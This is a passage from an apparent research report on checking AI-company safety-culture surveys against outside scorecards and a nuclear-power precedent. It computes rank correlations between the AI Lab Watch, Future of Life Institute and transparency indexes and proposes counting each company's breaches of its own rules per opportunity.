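| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | February 2026 | Missed | Missed | In time |
| Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework | April 2026 | Missed | Missed | In time |
| OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Missed | Missed | In time |
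| Meta issued version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework | By June 2026 | Missed | Missed | In time |
| Six companies signed the White House accord | September 2026 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

These changes would raise some scores and lower others, so a researcher can't correct for the scores' age by taking a few points off every company. Anthropic's B- on the Seoul tracker is for a policy that still included the promise to pause. xAI's grade is for a draft, and the final framework contained firmer rules in some places and weaker ones in others.

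Meta's old scores may now be too low. In its new framework, the company promises to publish a specification of how it intends each frontier model to behave, then report how well the model follows it. It also promises to assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and, where appropriate, send the authorities a summary. Meta had not yet published a detailed specification when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 0% for sharing information on risks. Anyone rescoring that category today would have to decide how much credit to give the new promises before Meta has carried them out.

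## What they add as validation criteria

The closest precedent for checking a safety culture survey against outside records comes from American nuclear power, where Morrow and colleagues compared what staff said about their plants with records from the regulator and an industry body. Their results suggest how strong a relationship researchers can hope to find with good data, but the data on AI companies are much worse.

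### The nuclear precedent

The survey ran from June to August 2010 at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States. About 100 randomly chosen people at each site received an invitation, and 2,876 people gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They rated statements about their workplace on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and sorted them into nine groups, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and a questioning attitude.

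The researchers tested whether colleagues at a site agreed about it more than strangers would, because a site's average means little if they don't. The averages were stable enough for the survey as a whole and for four of the nine groups. The researchers then correlated each site's average with eleven measures of its performance in the same year and the next. An asterisk marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

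| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings caused by human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings caused by failure to spot and fix problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that worried the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26* |
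| Level of extra oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The correlations are moderate at best. At the strongest, −0.45, the survey accounted for about a fifth of the variation between sites on that measure. Even with 63 sites, the estimates are imprecise. For emergency shutdowns in 2010, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to −0.13.

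Injuries, the most obvious outcome, were the only measure that the overall survey score did not match in either year. The score matched smaller, more frequent events better. Shutdowns were counted per 7,000 hours of reactor operation and injuries per 200,000 hours worked, so a site didn't look worse just because it logged more hours.

Sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the regulator the following year (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that people go to the regulator when they lose confidence in their employer's own process. If a regulator published such complaints for each AI company, they might be a better outcome measure than the incidents a company chooses to disclose.

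The study has limits that would also apply to AI. It surveyed each site only once, so it compares sites with one another and can't show that a site becomes safer when its culture improves. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite it as evidence that performance improves as culture does, but a single survey can't support that claim. The 2010 performance data also cover the whole year, so poor performance in the spring could have lowered the summer's survey scores. The 2011 data avoid that problem, and the average correlation is almost the same (−0.27, against −0.26 in 2010). But a site that performed poorly before the survey may well have continued to do so in 2011, so earlier performance could still help explain the correlation.

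Earlier research gives similar figures. In the meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues review, culture correlates at −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries, and at 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' own reports of how safely they behave. The second range is probably stronger partly because the same people reported on both the culture and their own behavior. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but none was significant. A study of AI companies would have about as small a sample, since METR lists twelve with a published safety framework.

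### Six companies in three rankings

Even without culture data, a researcher can check whether the scorecards agree with one another. Six companies appear in AI Lab Watch, the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and the transparency index by Wan and colleagues. The table gives each company's rank among the six, with its score in brackets. For AI Lab Watch, it uses the last scores before Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site and weights the seven categories equally.

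| Company | AI Lab Watch | Safety index | Transparency index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 (26.3) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (46) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (19.6) | 3 (2.08) | 2 (41) |
| OpenAI | 3 (16.1) | 2 (2.31) | 3 (35) |
| xAI | 4 (5.3) | 4 (1.17) | 6 (14) |
| Meta | 5 (4.7) | 5 (1.10) | 5 (31) |
| DeepSeek | 6 (1.4) | 6 (1.02) | 4 (32) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The calculation squares the difference between each company's two ranks and adds up the squares. With six companies, the correlation is 1 minus 1/35 of that sum.

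| Pair | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch and safety index | 2 | 0.94 |
| AI Lab Watch and transparency index | 8 | 0.77 |
| Safety index and transparency index | 10 | 0.71 |

With six companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at 5%, so only the first pair's correlation is significant, and even that result is fragile. Meta and xAI tie on AI Lab Watch's July scores, and the first two correlations become 0.93 and 0.81. With Stein-Perlman's own weights, Meta moves ahead of xAI and the first correlation falls to 0.89, at the threshold.

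Most of the agreement comes from the same three companies leading every time. Two rankings of six companies that agree on the top three but order each half at random will correlate at 0.77 on average. (The ranks 1 to 6 have a total squared distance of 17.5 from their midpoint, and the gap between the two halves accounts for 13.5 of it.) AI Lab Watch and the transparency index also correlate at 0.77, because they put the top three in the same order and the bottom three in opposite orders.

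A culture survey that put Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ahead of the other three would therefore correlate well with any of these scorecards. That correlation wouldn't show whether the survey had measured culture or something else the three share, such as large safety teams or staff who know what a good answer looks like. To tell which, a researcher would need the survey to rank companies correctly within each group of three, where the scorecards disagree.

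The two safety ratings also share material, because the Future of Life Institute's safety index uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its existential safety domain. Its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's list of indicators. Without the existential safety domain, the safety index's correlation with AI Lab Watch is still 0.89 or above, so the borrowed list probably didn't create the agreement. Dropping both domains lowers that correlation to 0.77 and raises the safety index's correlation with the transparency index from 0.71 to 0.89.

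That reversal is mostly due to DeepSeek. It failed both domains, partly because it has no safety framework, and it rises from sixth to fourth when they are removed. Removing the domains also changes what the index measures, so the drop to 0.77 doesn't prove contamination. But if one company's position can determine which pair of scorecards agrees best, the correlations are too unstable to validate anything.

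Another weakness of the transparency index is that a company's score could depend on how much effort it puts into answering the scorers. The index still has the most consistent scoring of the three, as its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores in 2025, a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.78. Wan and colleagues then sent the companies their provisional results and invited replies. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points in the process, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average rise was slightly larger than the nine points between Google, in second place here, and DeepSeek, in fourth.

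### Why ratings of the same company differ

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In an early version of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019), the scores of five rating agencies had an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan. The paper sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts.

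Differences of scope, where one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying, accounted for 38%. Differences of measurement, where agencies judge the same thing by different evidence, accounted for 56%. For example, one might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in weight accounted for only 6%.

Weights seem to matter little for AI Lab Watch too, since equal weights only swap Meta and xAI.

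DeepSeek's high place on the transparency index seems partly due to the index's scope. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for disclosing its use of computing power, a subject neither safety rating scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. But limiting the index to its ten indicators on risks and mitigations hardly brings its scores closer to the two safety ratings. Its correlation with the safety index rises from 0.71 to 0.75, and its correlation with AI Lab Watch falls from 0.77 to 0.67. Even on risk, the transparency index gives points for publishing information, while the other two also score how good the practice is.

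AI Lab Watch and the safety index rank companies identically when they judge the same subject in a similar way. On risk assessment, both put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta tied, and DeepSeek last. They disagree over second place overall because of other categories, such as planning, where AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 26% and OpenAI nothing. Both projects rely heavily on the companies' own test reports, so a misleading report could distort both sets of scores.

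Google DeepMind's safety framework is a clearer example of two organizations scoring the same document differently. SaferAI rated it slightly below Meta's. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators but did their own scoring, and they gave Google DeepMind 2.45 points, close to OpenAI's 2.55 and far above Meta's 1.62. Since the framework and the indicators were the same, the reviewers must have judged the text differently or given some indicators more weight.

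One possible reason is that a rater's overall view of a firm influences its scores in specific categories, which Berg and colleagues call a rater effect. A reviewer who respects Google DeepMind's research may read its framework generously. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't test for this. The same effect could make a culture survey look valid when it isn't, because a company's good reputation may lead both its employees to rate its culture highly and outside reviewers to grade it generously.

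Scorecards can also differ because they were compiled at different times. The White House study reported that, by the end of 2024, eleven of sixteen companies had published nothing about protecting model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their thirteen companies disclosed protective measures, partly in response to the index. A researcher who compared the two results without checking the dates could mistake new disclosures for a disagreement between scorers.

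In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) notes that investors can check credit ratings against defaults, but ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check against. He expects ESG raters to keep disagreeing for that reason. AI safety scorecards also lack such an outcome, so a scorecard can be wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that ESG scores, though noisy, contain real information, especially about stock returns. They oppose forcing the agencies to adopt one standard because that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. A culture researcher could likewise compare a survey with several scorecards separately. Averaging the scorecards first would cancel out their errors only if the errors were independent, and they aren't, because the scorecards rely on too many of the same documents.

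### Matching an indicator to part of a survey

An overall score combines many things that have little to do with culture. The small efforts publish a score for each indicator, so a researcher can pick the scores that match a particular part of a survey.

Companies with similar totals can score very differently on individual criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and its companion sheet, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), score five companies' frameworks in detail. The totals for risk analysis range only from 26% for Anthropic to 36% for Meta. But for setting a limit on acceptable risk, which is part of that total, xAI scored 57%, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. On identifying risks, xAI came last with 5%.

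If a survey asked employees whether they know how much risk their company is willing to accept, it would make sense to compare their answers with the company's score for setting a risk limit rather than its total score, which would hide nearly all the variation. The table lists suggested matches for some of the groups of statements in the nuclear survey.

| Part of the nuclear survey | Closest public evidence on AI companies | Main problem |
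| --- | --- | --- |
| Willingness to raise concerns | SaferAI's indicator on whether staff can speak up | It scores what the company promises |
| Management commitment | The White House study's point for empowering safety teams | Only two of 16 companies earned it |
| Questioning attitude | Indicators on open-ended searches for unknown risks | All five companies scored between 0% and 3% |
| Cautious decision-making | SaferAI's indicator on halting development | Few companies have had to act on the policy |
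| Priority of safety over production | Breaches, and rules weakened shortly before a release | There are few cases, and companies dispute some |
| Supervisors, training | None | Outsiders can't observe them |

In the nuclear study, a questioning attitude and cautious decision-making were linked to performance most often. Unfortunately, the public evidence on a questioning attitude shows almost no differences between companies. The weakest part of the survey was personal responsibility, where nearly everyone agreed with statements about their own duty to report problems (an average of 6.54 out of 7). The questions in an AI survey should therefore be mainly about the organisation.

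Researchers need to choose which parts of a survey to match with which indicators before they see the results. Nine survey parts and SaferAI's 65 indicators make 585 possible pairs, and about 29 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

### Wider coverage and frozen scores

A researcher who surveyed staff at Microsoft, which both larger indexes now omit, could still use the small projects' scores. But pooling those projects' companies into a larger sample would mix incompatible scores, because nobody knows how a B- from the Seoul tracker converts into a percentage from the White House study. It would be better to apply one project's rules, ideally the White House study's, to every company. With all 29 companies that the projects cover between them, an ordinary correlation would need to reach only about 0.37 to be significant, compared with 0.81 for six companies.

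Old scores are also useful because later events can't have influenced them. AI Lab Watch stopped updating its scores in September 2025, so a researcher could test whether they predicted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The same test with a current scorecard could be circular, because its scorers may have marked OpenAI down for the attack.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index can be used to test AI Lab Watch's final ranking, from ten months earlier. With Stein-Perlman's own weights, that ranking of the six companies correlates at 0.94 with their order in the index. The index's previous edition correlates no more strongly with the new order. Stein-Perlman's weights had put Meta above xAI, and Axios reports that Meta rose to fourth in the full index while xAI fell to seventh.

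This is less impressive than it sounds, because the same three companies still ranked highest. AI Lab Watch's ranking is worse at predicting change. It correlates at only 0.60 with how much each company's index score rose or fell between December 2025 and July 2026, or 0.37 with equal weights, and six companies are too few for either figure to mean much. A later scorecard is also still a judgement, so a better test would use events instead.

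### Breaches as outcomes

A dated breach of a company's own rule is the closest public equivalent to the nuclear regulator's inspection findings. Because it concerns conduct and its date is known, a researcher can check whether an earlier survey predicted it.

A raw count of breaches would favour companies that promise little. Among the cases described earlier, the alleged breaches since September 2025 all involve OpenAI or Google, whose safety scores are among the highest.

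The remedy is to count breaches per opportunity, much as the nuclear study counted shutdowns per hour of operation. An opportunity could be one checkable rule that applies to one model release. Take two invented companies:

| Company | Releases | Checkable rules | Opportunities | Breaches | Breach rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 8 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

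Company A has four times as many breaches as Company B but a lower rate. Company B's rate is very uncertain, since one breach in four opportunities is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. A company with no rules has no rate, so the researcher should record the rate as missing, not zero.

Watchtower lists possible breaches, but that isn't enough to calculate the rate, because it doesn't list every time a company kept a rule. Its staff may also watch some companies more closely than others. To calculate the rate, somebody has to check every rule against every release, including those with no apparent breach.

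### A feasible study

A researcher could start with the twelve companies on METR's list and ask whether those with stronger cultures break fewer of their own rules over the following year.

Before the survey, the research team would save each company's framework and list the rules that outsiders can check, such as "publish a risk tier for each new model" but not "maintain adequate security." The team would publish the list, its method for counting opportunities and its planned analysis, so that nobody could adjust them after seeing the results.

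It would then survey a random sample of staff at each company. The nuclear study's target of at least 30 replies per site is a reasonable minimum here too. The sample should include people who decide on releases as well as people who build and test models. An independent university team should hold the answers, because employees may be less frank if they think their employer can read them.

For the next twelve months, two people who don't know the survey results would independently check each release against the rules. They would put each case into one of four groups:

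- The company kept the rule.
- The company clearly broke the rule, because it exceeded a stated number or failed to publish something it had promised to publish.
- The case is disputed, because the company has offered a specific reading of the wording, or a specific fact, that would excuse it.
- The public evidence is insufficient.

A company's general statement that it complied with its policies wouldn't make a case disputed. Under these rules, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 would be a clear breach, and the cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think would be disputed. OpenAI's missing risk tiers would probably be a clear breach, since its reply didn't point to any published tiers.

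The main analysis would count only clear breaches, and a second would add the disputed ones. If the results differed, the team would have to report that the conclusion depends on who is right in the disputes, and should not settle them afterwards in whichever way supports the survey's results. The breach rate would exclude cases with insufficient evidence, but the team should report how many each company had, because a company could otherwise improve its rate by publishing less.

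Some breaches come in clusters. A single decision may have caused all twelve of OpenAI's missing risk tiers, so counting them as twelve independent breaches would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The simplest solution is to calculate one breach rate per company and correlate those rates with the survey averages.

Rules that a company weakens during the year should be counted separately, though this count may not distinguish the leading companies very well. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, so those reversals are little help in judging which of the four has the better culture.

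AI Lab Watch's frozen scores could serve as a second predictor of breaches, to compare with the survey. If they predicted breaches as well as the survey did, the expensive survey would have added little to what outsiders already knew.

The study's greatest weakness would be its small sample. With twelve companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, but the strongest overall correlation in the nuclear study was 0.45. If the true correlation were 0.4, the study would detect it only about one time in four. An observed correlation of −0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.79 to 0.23, which includes both a very strong relationship and none.

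A culture survey may not get even twelve companies to take part. If companies agreed at the same rate as they did to Stanford CRFM's request for transparency reports (30%), about four of the twelve would take part. One company that declined told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy, and another said that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies. A request to question employees about safety would probably meet more resistance, and companies with poor cultures might be the most likely to refuse.

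Repeating the survey every year would help more than waiting for new companies to appear. The team could then check whether a fall in a company's score tends to come before a rise in its breaches. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of stable differences between companies, such as size and wealth, which a single survey can't do. Morrow and colleagues recommend repeated surveys for much the same reason. The first year would work best as a pilot, mainly to test whether two people can agree on what counts as a breach.

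### How each effort measures up

The next table tests the small efforts against the properties of a good validation criterion.

| Effort | Relevance to culture | Agreement between scorers | Spread between companies | Date of evidence | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch | Low, with no governance category since 2025 | Unknown, with one scorer | Wide overall, tiny on some categories | September 2025 | Predicting later events |
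| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Low | Unknown | F to B- | February 2025 | Companies that other projects omit |
| White House study | One close indicator out of 30 | 75.6% | 13% to 83% | December 2024 | Rules that others can reuse |
| SaferAI | One group of indicators | Not measured | 3% to 63% on culture | Version of each framework | Matching parts of a survey |
| Watchtower | Higher, because it covers conduct | Unknown | Few cases | Date of each event | Finding possible breaches |

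All five are independent of a staff survey in that different people supply the answers. They are much less independent of a document-based culture measure, which might give points for the same policies.

Watchtower adds the most for a culture researcher, even though it is the only one of the five without scores. SaferAI's indicators come next, provided the researcher treats them as evidence of what companies promise. The overall scores add the least, because they mostly confirm that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are ahead of the rest, which the larger indexes already show.

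None of the five closely reflects daily work. The nuclear regulator's inspectors examined what happened inside a plant and could trace a finding to its cause, such as a worker who did maintenance without an approved work order. When a system card lacks a required section, outsiders can't tell whether an engineer skipped a test, a manager overruled someone who objected, or a lawyer took the section out. Survey respondents would see only some of these causes. The engineers could have an excellent safety culture and say so truthfully, while a few executives or lawyers caused every breach on the list. The survey would then fail to predict breaches even if it measured the engineers' culture correctly.
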